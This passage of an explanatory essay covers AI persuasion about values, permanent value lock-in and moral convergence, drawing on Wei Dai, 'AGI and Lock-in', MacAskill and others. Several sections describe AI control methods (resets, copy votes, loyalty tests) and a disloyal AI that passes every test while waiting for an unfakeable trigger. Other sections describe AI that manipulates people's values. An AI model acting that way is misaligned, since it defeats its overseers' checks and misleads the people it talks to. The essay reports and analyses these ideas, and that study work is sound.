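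The example probably understates the risk because people in it meet ideas at random, whereas a persuader would show them traps first. Someone who had already fallen into a trap might also sincerely want everyone else to hear about it, and if people had a duty to listen, they would have to.

Traps, meaning arguments that harm people who think them through, make it hard for a society to be discerning, in the sense of accepting good arguments and rejecting harmful ones. People usually find out whether an argument is harmful by thinking it through, and by then a trap has already harmed them.

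### Why philosophical argument may be easy to exploit

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, has argued for years that arguments about values are particularly open to abuse, mainly because nobody has a reliable way to check them. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and an experiment can refute a theory in physics, but philosophers don't agree on what makes a philosophical argument correct. Dai uses "metaphilosophy" to mean the study of what philosophy is and which ways of reasoning about it are reliable.

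The attack Dai worries about looks like a normal conversation about what people ought to do. A thoughtful friend might write any of the messages, but an AI has chosen each one to move the listener toward a particular conclusion. That conclusion may rest on a philosophical error that neither the listener nor the listener's own AI can detect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with Dai and has argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one.

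Dai doesn't think that asking your own AI for the best counterarguments is much of a defence, because people can fall for bad counterarguments as easily as for bad arguments, and an AI can always find some persuasive ones. It might even make things worse. If your AI answered every argument with a superhumanly persuasive reply, your friends might stop telling you what they think, for fear that the AI would talk you into the opposite.

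Dai also points out that people who are unsure what they value are easier to exploit. Suppose someone threatens to create and torture a huge number of simulated people unless you hand over your resources. If you were certain that happiness can make up for suffering, you could refuse and use those resources to create enough happy people to outweigh the harm. If you suspect that nothing can make up for suffering, you have a reason to give in. This is extortion rather than persuasion, but a persuader could exploit the same doubt. Open-mindedness about ethics, which most people would want in an advanced society, therefore also makes that society easier to exploit.

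Another weakness is social. Dai regards morality as largely a status game, in which people gain standing by professing the right values. They can't easily discuss this, because admitting that you hold a moral view for status lowers your status. A persuader might then not need a good argument if it could make a view look like the one admired people hold. The people it persuaded would have a reason not to examine why they had changed their minds.

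Dai doesn't expect a solution in time. Defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least several decades, judging by the slow progress of similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. This is one of Dai's reasons for wanting a long pause in AI development.

On Forethought's podcast, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can most easily train an AI on tasks whose results they can score. They can easily score whether an AI changed a listener's mind, but not whether the listener was right to change it, at least when the subject is ethics. AI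 could therefore become very persuasive about values well before it becomes wise about them.

Dai's argument is strongest on whether people could detect this kind of manipulation, and weaker on how much harm would follow. One person who debated the subject with Dai online put the chance that solving AI persuasion would prevent an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, at roughly 1 in 1,000. They reasoned that this would require that people choose to use AI for such manipulation, that attack beats defence or people neglect their defences, and that the results are severe enough to destroy those prospects.

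The same person put the risk from AI that doesn't try to do what its users want about a hundred times higher than the risk from persuasion, while Dai thought it was only one to five times as large. If the risk from such AI is 10%, Dai's ratio puts the risk from persuasion at between 2% and 10%. The other participant called the figures behind the lower estimate "very fake". Neither side had data, and their estimates differ at least twentyfold, which suggests that nobody knows much about this risk.

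### Ideas that prevent their own revision

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a related worry in the Forethought essay on convergence. They say one way humanity could survive and still miss a very good future is that false beliefs might spread better than true ones. Some ideas might be so potent that most people who considered them would adopt them. Such ideas might also discourage any further change of mind, so that people could never abandon them, "like epistemic black holes".

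This resembles Neyman's trap, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about non-moral views. Factual beliefs can also be hard to escape. Suppose people come to believe that a hostile AI has secretly taken over the mind of anyone who disagrees with them. They would then see each objection as another sign of the takeover, and the more patiently someone argued with them, the more suspicious they would become. They might do terrible things even though their values had not changed.

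The 2012 commenter's exception was a belief held with complete certainty, which even a perfect reasoner can't revise. A perfect reasoner would never become completely certain from ordinary, fallible evidence, but people sometimes do. An idea that persuaded most people that doubting it was wicked or dangerous could leave them as unwilling to give it up as if they had been certain of it from the start.

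This kind of self-protecting idea would also make it harder for a society to correct itself. Most Germans rejected Nazism after the war, but people who held such an idea would be unable to change their minds in the same way, even if outsiders defeated them.

### Whether any idea is that powerful

It is far from clear that such ideas exist, and the record so far suggests that they don't. No known idea comes close to persuading most of the people who merely consider it. Neyman's examples are Christianity and Islam, but most of their followers grew up with them, and even Christianity took centuries to win over the Roman Empire. Many people also know a good deal about both religions, and each of these people can have been permanently won over by at most one. Adopting an idea doesn't usually settle the matter permanently either, since people often leave religions and political movements.

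Most of a society could still adopt a less persuasive idea if people considered it often enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that each time people consider an idea, 2% of those who haven't yet adopted it do so, and that nobody later gives it up. If each occasion is independent of the last, just over half will have adopted it after 35 occasions. In practice the occasions wouldn't be independent, because people who have rejected an idea ten times are probably harder to convince than people who have never heard it. An AI that found a new argument each time might overcome some of this resistance, though probably not all of it.

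In response to the historical record, Neyman argues that nobody has yet used powerful AI to search for viral ideas. People have explored only a tiny fraction of possible ideas, so it would be very surprising if they had already found one near the upper limit of virality. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on history, but it isn't evidence that traps exist. The upper limit might be quite low, because people are busy, stubborn and attached to what they already believe. Neyman also expects defences to improve and doesn't know whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

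However, a persuader wouldn't need one idea that works on everybody. Neyman defines virality for each person separately, and an AI that could accurately simulate people's reactions could search for whatever works on each of them. It might bring two neighbours to the same conclusion by appealing to fairness with one and tradition with the other. Human movements have mostly had to rely on a few messages for everyone, so their failure to win over most of the people they reached is weaker evidence that this kind of campaign would fail.

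## The view that such a society can fix its values, good or bad

Alerus and the commenters argued about whether people would give in to a persuader. A society with strong AI might be able to make persuasion matter much less by choosing a set of values, building machines that hold them, and giving those machines enough power to keep the values in force whatever anyone later argued.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for this view in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that strong AI would make it feasible to keep a detailed record of almost any values intact, and to build an institution that acts on those values competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

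They argue that people could fix a society's values, and they spend little time on whether anyone would. They allow that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its founders couldn't later change, and that most people might come to similar views after thinking for long enough. But if they are right about what is possible, a society could make many different values permanent, including harmful ones.

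### Why regimes have not lasted so far

No regime has kept its values fixed for close to a million years, which seems to count against this view. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the usual causes of a regime's collapse could disappear.

Regimes fall partly because of other countries. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", Alerus's own example, lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign armies to fear. Other countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with.

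Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It may matter less elsewhere, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This source of change also needn't apply to AI systems, since they don't have to die.

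Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or decline to stop them. A regime whose soldiers and police were loyal machines would not have this weakness. New technologies have also changed values, but this will stop at technological maturity, and perhaps earlier if one group is so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

All this weakens the historical evidence against permanent values. It doesn't show that anyone could build a regime free of these weaknesses. That depends on whether machines can store values and keep acting on them.

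### Storing values for a billion years

Writing preserves values poorly. The Bible still influences people, but it doesn't contain enough for anyone to work out what its writers would have said about embryo research, and nobody can ask them. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain or, if that technology comes too late, an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. The founders could use such a mind to preserve a commitment to democracy, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some group of people would have wanted.

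Small errors occur in digital storage and would add up over a very long time. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of failure, and Finnveden worked out a rough answer.

He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which each bit, a single 0 or 1, has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day. Over a billion years, a single unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. Finnveden's remedy is to store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. With five copies, the data goes wrong only if at least three copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the daily chance for each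 bit is about

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³².

A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and a billion years has about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 0.01% chance of even one lasting error.

| Copies of each bit | Result for a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2 million errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

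That leaves larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre. Finnveden supposed that the institution keeps the data at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and replaces a lost site within a day. The data is lost only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ per day and about 0.04% over a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, and the total risk is about 0.05%.

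Trammell worried that spending 96% of storage on backups would leave a civilisation at a disadvantage against rivals. Finnveden agreed that this would happen if the civilisation protected all its files this way, but answered that protecting only a few crucial ones, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take little storage.

The calculation assumes that somebody keeps supplying power and replacing worn-out machines, and that failures are independent. The second assumption is much less likely to hold for sites than for bits. If an event that destroys all five sites at once has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a billion years is 63%. This is more than a thousand times the risk that Finnveden calculated. An institution could reduce the danger by spreading to other planets, but adding backups cannot remove a cause of failure that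 they all share.

### Keeping a mind loyal while it learns

Even a perfectly stored mind can change its values once it starts to think. An AI that runs an institution has to learn new facts and find new ways to handle problems. If its values were stored separately from what it learns, learning would not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the same may be true of an AI's values, in which case experience could occasionally shift them.

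Their remedy relies on being able to restart a digital mind from its original state. Suppose an institution exists to preserve democracy, and after 100,000 years a citizen makes a thousand digital copies of herself and demands a vote for each. The AIs that have governed all this time may have drifted, so the institution starts up a copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift. The institution tells it only what it needs to know about the case and asks for a decision.

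How the institution presents the facts could still influence the decision, so it starts several copies and gives them the evidence in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something has gone wrong. The copies can discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. The institution can also show a copy that hasn't heard the arguments a summary of the decision. If this copy is sure that the decision breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats that as a sign of drift.

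Majority votes deal with random mistakes. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. But a vote doesn't help if they all make the same mistake for the same reason.

For routine work, the institution would often reset its AIs to a state it had already tested. Some jobs, such as research, take too long for that, so copies that had spent much less time on the problem would supervise the researchers and approve each new design. The institution would also test whether its AIs stayed loyal in simulated emergencies.

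A disloyal AI might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody can yet factor. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervising an AI closely whenever it receives such an input, and inspecting its internal workings for signs of disloyalty, though it is uncertain whether inspection will be good enough. Frequent resets and harsh tests might be cruel if AIs can suffer, but that wouldn't deter an unscrupulous ruler.

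The checks might sometimes reveal an argument that reliably changes the AIs' values or leaves them hopelessly divided. A cautious institution could refuse to consider it, choose some tolerable answer to the question at hand, and build simpler AIs to recognize the argument and keep it away from the others. Neyman thinks thorough moral exploration requires the opposite, a duty to listen. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, or stop all technological and social change so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

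### Keeping everyone else from interfering

An institution with perfectly loyal AIs could still lose power to a rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore consider a dominant institution, one that has no serious military or economic rival, can produce as many loyal AIs as it likes, and wants to stay in power. Its AIs do all the work it needs, from growing food to commanding the army, so people can't bring it down by going on strike.

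People could still attack such a society, so in principle it could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year. In the past, computing has become between about 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, and strong AI would probably also make the world much richer.

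*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could destroy it, building a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

The institution might not need to control what people believe. Dictators censor ideas partly because they depend on human supporters who might change their minds. If the institution's essential supporters were loyal AIs, it could let people argue about anything, because they couldn't threaten it even if they turned against it. But if hearing certain ideas would make the AIs disloyal, the institution might have to suppress those ideas everywhere.

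The values people hold could therefore differ from the values that govern their society. Someone might persuade every living person to adopt new values without changing how the world is run. The institution could also let people vote on changes while preventing revolutions, but its founders would have to decide that at the start.

### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that AIs would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. But they know of no convincing objection to complete stability.

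They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, and perhaps dealing with powerful alien civilisations. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly well supported.

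These estimates assume that people can align AI, or make it pursue the goals they intend. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is easier for a dominant institution than for competing companies, because its AIs need only be about as capable as humans, and it can forbid faster rivals and so use slow, expensive methods. But the institution has to become dominant first, and people may deploy strong AI widely before anybody has solved alignment. In that case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world, which would not restore ordinary human politics.

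### Immortal rulers, designed successors and unshakeable beliefs

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lasting control of this kind is reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

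He accepts the argument for institutions run by AI, and compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means. He also thinks that two countries could enforce a treaty indefinitely if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it, so permanent arrangements might not require a single world power.

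Immortality would more directly help rulers keep their values in force. In MacAskill's example, a Stalin able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Ordinary people who lived for thousands of years could have a similar but smaller effect, since new generations would no longer replace them.

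Even if the rulers did die, they could design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AIs, and whoever builds them will choose the AIs' values. With enough technology, parents might also be able to choose their children's values. Forethought's essay contrasts this with the usual fictional dystopia, in which people secretly hate the regime. A dictator who had designed people to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them.

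Designed successors could be a problem in a democracy too. According to a remark often credited to the physicist Max Planck, new scientific ideas win because the people who rejected them die. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on young people who don't fully share their parents' values. Well-meaning parents might end that progress by making sure their children held the values the parents thought were right.

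People might also alter their own minds. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who chooses to be certain that their religion is true, and a political extremist who proves their loyalty by making their support for the party permanent. Others might do the same under social pressure, to show how much they abhor a view their community condemns. The tools for altering minds might also make values change faster, but not in people who have used them to rule out further change.

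This is direct rewiring, not the persuasion that Alerus and the commenters were debating. But a persuader who couldn't rewire anyone might still talk people into rewiring themselves. Such rewiring also complicates Alerus's point that people would use technology to improve themselves and guard against manipulation, because the change that prevents anyone from manipulating the zealot into leaving the religion also prevents anyone from showing them that it is mistaken.

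MacAskill also suggests that if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to settle the stars might keep them forever. This would fix who owns the stars, but not necessarily what the owners value. He notes in Forethought's collected essays that ideas could still spread between settlements even if their borders never moved.

### Using power to gain time

A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first expect to stay in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises faster than people age.

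To see how this works, suppose that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing control in the first period, and that the risk halves in each period after that. The chance that they never lose control is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

If the risk had stayed at 10% per period, their chance of lasting ten periods would be about 35%, and they would almost certainly lose power eventually. The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 10% in the first period, then a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, they would still lose control eventually, though it might take an extremely long time. Forethought's general condition is that the risks over all time must have a finite sum.

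The halving of the risk is only an assumption, and past rulers haven't managed it. But strong AI could help a regime deal with most of the things that have brought rulers down, and the example shows that a regime needn't be secure at the start to have a good chance of lasting forever. The values it starts with may also matter less than those it holds when the risk becomes small. A government that took power only to prevent a war might later start fixing laws in place, and then beliefs.

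A society could use the same process to keep its options open. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society on course for one of the best possible futures, whatever that turns out to be. He imagines that the country leading in AI pauses development for a month. At the end of the month, its leaders decide they need another, and then several more. Each short delay would give people a chance to see that they needed longer to think, so they wouldn't have to agree on a pause of decades at the start.

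### Why a permanent state may come eventually

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give a reason to expect permanence that doesn't depend on any particular technology. Suppose that each year there is some fixed chance that society enters a state it will never leave. Over a long enough time, it almost certainly will. If the chance is p a year, the probability that it has happened within n years is

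1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000.

The yearly chance of entering a permanent state might not stay constant. People could learn to avoid such states, and if the chance fell quickly enough, they might avoid them forever. *AGI and Lock-in* answers that if all the permanent states that once looked possible have become permanently very unlikely, society has already made at least one thing about itself stable. For example, a world that reliably prevents tyranny for a million years has made its freedom from tyranny stable.

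The argument doesn't show which state society will enter, and extinction is one possibility. Suppose the yearly chance of permanently adopting good values is 0.08%, and the chance of permanently adopting harmful ones is 0.02%. The society then has a one in five chance of ending up with harmful values. A persuader who raised the yearly chance of adopting harmful values to 0.08% would increase that to one in two. Persuasion could therefore have permanent effects even if most of the changes it caused were temporary, because some might still be in place when the society's values became fixed.

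### Wei Dai's objection

When Finnveden posted a summary of *AGI and Lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, Dai objected that a society could preserve its values perfectly and still be argued into acting against them.

He imagines a civilisation that has permanently adopted hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. It devotes its resources to making hedonium, a hypothetical material designed to generate as much pleasure as possible. An AI then comes across a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw shared by AIs throughout the civilisation, and the new design actually maximises something else, perhaps something worthless.

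The civilisation switches to the new design, even though nobody has tampered with its stored values and its AIs still sincerely want to maximize pleasure. Restarting the original AI doesn't help, because it has the same flaw. A majority vote doesn't help either, because the copies all find the argument convincing. Their shared flaw defeats both safeguards, just as a single event can defeat five backup sites by destroying them all.

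The civilisation could try to protect itself by committing to its existing design of hedonium instead of to pleasure in general. But Dai points out that this design might already be poor, or might not produce pleasure at all. The AIs might also make other mistakes, such as accepting a flawed argument for making more hedonium through acausal trade, a kind of cooperation with distant civilisations that they could never contact.

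Finnveden broadly agreed that any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values will have to worry about whether its reasoning is sound. But he thought it could do a lot to improve its chances, for example by repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many different people and AIs review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a right answer, because it would have plenty of time and because open-minded people determined to find the truth don't easily get permanently stuck on a mistake. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

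Using different kinds of AI addresses the shared flaw better than using more copies of one AI, but it works only if the AIs have different weaknesses. As Dai has argued elsewhere, nobody has a reliable way to check philosophical arguments, so a civilisation might not find out which weaknesses its AIs had in common.

Dai also doubted that a civilisation could build a filter that caught every argument exploiting a flaw in its reasoning, even if it were willing to halt philosophy. Finnveden replied that it could, "by being unreasonably conservative". Under this approach, most AIs would stick to narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea.

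Fixing a society's values could also require great sacrifices. Dai noted that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so a civilisation might not be able to stop doing philosophy and keep inventing. He also questioned how useful it is to know that permanent values are feasible if the only way to achieve them sacrifices 99% of what the universe could be worth. Riedel stressed that the claim was only about feasibility. Dai replied that feasibility already seemed clear to him if people would accept extreme sacrifices, and that he wanted to know whether smaller ones could be enough.

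Halting philosophy would probably set back some values more than others. A civilisation that wants to maximize pleasure has to understand what pleasure is, so if it stops thinking too early, it may get very little of what it wants. A ruling family that just wants obedience has less to work out. It might lose the chance to settle other galaxies, but it might not care. A halt could therefore suit crude and harmful values better than thoughtful ones, so Dai's objection gives little reassurance about the risk of a permanent tyranny.

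### Resisting good arguments

These methods work whether or not the values they protect are good. Suppose an eighteenth-century empire whose rulers approved of slavery had been able to build the institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. After some decades, a few of its AIs read the arguments for abolition and find them convincing. The institution shows a summary of their conclusion to a fresh copy of the original AI, which is certain that it was built to defend slavery, among other things. The copy reports that the others have drifted, and the institution resets them. If the arguments keep convincing AIs, the institution stops all its AIs from reading them.

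From the empire's point of view, the system has worked as it should. It would have treated an argument for massacring half the population the same way. The founders could have allowed for change through voting or moral reflection, but they would have had to want that, and persuaders with worse aims than the abolitionists could have used it too. Without it, the empire can't be argued into ruin, as Alerus expected of an advanced society, or into freeing its slaves.

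## The view that continued argument would lead to better values

Any society that protected its values as the slave-owning empire did would also make its mistakes permanent. Nearly every past society accepted some practice that most people now find appalling, and it would be surprising if today's societies had made no such mistakes.

The case for staying open also includes a hopeful claim that if good arguments persuade even slightly more reliably than bad ones, a society with plenty of time and intelligence should gradually improve its values. It will sometimes accept a bad argument, but it can recover as long as people keep arguing, so on this view ending debate is the greater danger.

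### Time to think

Toby Ord's plan for humanity in *The Precipice* relies on this claim. He argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keep it there. Humanity would then be safe enough to begin what he calls the long reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best. It would try to bring about that future only after this period.

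Ord expects moral philosophers to play a central part, but he also wants scientists, engineers and economists involved, because people need to know which futures are possible as well as which are good. Most moral philosophy has dealt with how to avoid doing wrong. The study of what would be best is much less advanced, and a safe civilisation could spend as long on it as necessary. MacAskill, who has also promoted the idea, treats it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as one version of viatopia, a society on course for one of the best futures.

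Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had earlier suggested letting an AI work out where reflection would lead. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It then acts on the wishes people would share. If a man wants to ban a vaccine only because he wrongly believes it makes children ill, the AI would disregard his wish for a ban but keep his concern for children's health.

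The long reflection might take centuries, and persuaders could interfere the whole time. Yudkowsky's AI would work out the answer directly, so nobody could mislead people along the way. But the answer would depend on which changes to a person the AI treated as improvements, and people disagree about that too.

AI might also be better at ethics than people are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote in Forethought's essay on convergence, suggests that human brains are poorly suited to philosophy. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. If he is right, the long stalemate over ethics is weak evidence about whether ethical questions have answers. Many moral disagreements also rest on errors of fact or reasoning, which a more capable mind could point out. This is a good reason to expect a society with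 strong AI to argue more productively than any society has so far, provided that the AI uses these advantages to find the right answer rather than to win the argument.

### Whether argument favours whoever is right

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes the best-known case that continued argument would lead to better values. Early in Donald Trump's first term, several journalists concluded that facts don't change people's minds and that campaigners should rely on stories and emotional appeals. Alexander replied in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* that those methods work equally well for anybody. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about someone whose cancer had another cause. He calls such methods symmetric weapons and reasoned debate an asymmetric one, because the side that is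 right can usually find stronger evidence and better arguments.

Alexander says this kind of debate requires two people who talk by choice and with respect, have no audience to impress, and each accept that they might be wrong. He thinks such debates hardly ever happen, which is why people believe they don't work. They also change minds slowly. When he published a case against voting for Trump, several of Trump's supporters told him that it was the best they had read and that they were voting for Trump anyway. Alexander found this encouraging, since he has never changed his own mind because of one argument.

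A small advantage for the truth could become large if enough people take part. Suppose each person who thinks a moral question through has a 51% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of the others. A majority of 1,001 people will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 people about 98% of the time. But if each person's chance is 49%, a majority of 10,001 people will be wrong about 98% of the time. More argument makes a society's values better only if argument already tends to lead people to the truth, and those who hold the hopeful view have to show that it does.

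It is hard to show that argument favors the truth in ethics, because a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the premises. The persuaders who worry Wei Dai also don't meet Alexander's conditions. An AI that has chosen every message to lead a listener to a fixed conclusion isn't open to changing its own mind, even if it is polite. Alexander's argument is therefore a reason to protect debate that meets his conditions, but a much weaker reason to expect good results from the debate a society actually has.

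In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued from history that people tend to find moral truths. He pointed out that values have become more liberal over the centuries in societies with very different traditions. People have turned against slavery, torture and wars of conquest, and have come to see others as equals. If moral beliefs came only from genes and culture, we might expect them to change in different directions. Huemer thinks the best explanation for the shared direction is that liberal values are objectively correct and people have gradually discovered this.

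Economics, historical accident and pressure to conform could also explain the trend. For example, many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, so the arguments against it may have had to persuade people in only a few places. Jackson and Medvedev found that survey answers on most values have moved apart since 1981.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that how much progress people see depends on their values. They give the example of total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible. If Americans had never averaged fewer than four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. To a total utilitarian, the move to small families was arguably an enormous loss. The people who were never born can't object to it, and few people other than total utilitarians would call it a moral decline.

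### Why reflection might drive people apart

In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually form an accurate view of what makes the future good, and care enough to act on it. Some readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such widespread agreement is unlikely, even in fairly good conditions.

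People with very different values already agree on a lot. Almost everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for nearly any aim. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want will both build hospitals. Once technology has cured disease, they will want different things. The first might aim for a state of unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might see little value in that.

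People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have gone 10 metres from the same starting point. The walkers are bound to be close together now, but they may not be after 100 miles. If two of them walk in straight lines one degree apart, the gap between them grows from 17 centimetres after 10 metres to about 1.7 miles after 100 miles. Advanced technology could make people's directions differ much more, because they could alter their own minds and take advice from AIs with different training and personalities.

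People also may not want to act on what they would conclude after more reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of ethical reflection you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's. You would probably still buy the present. An AI adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but an argument that would convince you after a million years of thought may not convince you now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Many people would instead choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do.

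One reply is that great wealth would make people more generous, because they can usefully spend only a limited amount on themselves. Suppose someone gets k ln s of satisfaction from spending s dollars a year on themselves, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last. Suppose also that each dollar they give away adds 1. They do best by spending k on themselves and giving away the rest. If k is a million dollars, they give nothing on an income of a million and 99.9% of an income of a billion.

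But selfish wants needn't run out. A person might want twice as many years of bliss, more copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rival. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. People might also give generously to a misguided cause.

### With or without moral truths

Reflection could lead everyone to the correct values only if correct values exist. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and moral anti-realism denies this. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the right values under either view, though they think convergence is more likely if realism is true.

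If moral realism is true, better reasoning should at least bring people's beliefs about values closer together. But the moral truth might be very strange, and far from anything people now want. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily makes a person less willing to do it. If it doesn't, everyone could accept the truth and ignore it, as many people now believe they should give more to charity but don't. If it does, people have a reason to avoid learning that what they do is wrong, which may be why they dislike lectures about charity.

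Under anti-realism, there is no such truth for people to converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that what is right depends on people's own preferences, perhaps after ideal reflection. But people would also have to choose how to reflect, and they might differ on how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how much to let their values change.

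Even agreement on a moral theory wouldn't be enough. Two people who decide to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kinds of mind can produce those experiences most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no one has had. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting shared human preferences to settle these questions is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

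*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the deep future, gives more reason for hope about questions that experience can settle, because societies that pay attention abandon policies that fail. The essay's example is China's government advising Cuba's to adopt market reforms. But some disagreements might survive any amount of learning. One person might conclude that no life should exist, because that is the only way to prevent all suffering, and another that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows. If both views are consistent, a superintelligence that held either one could examine itself and see no reason to change. A society's final values would then depend partly on its initial ones, so a persuader who changed its values early on could affect which values it ended up with.

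In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. This is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each is, as a percentage of the value of the best future people could achieve. It isn't the chance of a good outcome. A 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of a worthless one would give a figure of 7%, but so would a future certain to be 7% as good as the best, which might still be far better than the world today.

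### Trading instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that improve the world by each person's standards. For example, someone who cares a lot about recycling could agree to stop dropping litter if someone who cares a lot about litter starts to recycle, and neither has to change the other's mind.

Trade can give a small group most of what it wants if other people don't want the same things. A rich collector who wanted every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could probably buy most of them, even with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would prefer the money. Similarly, most people might be content to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live and leave all the other galaxies to a minority who want to create as much happiness as possible, which would give both groups nearly everything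 they wanted. Superintelligent AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody could break.

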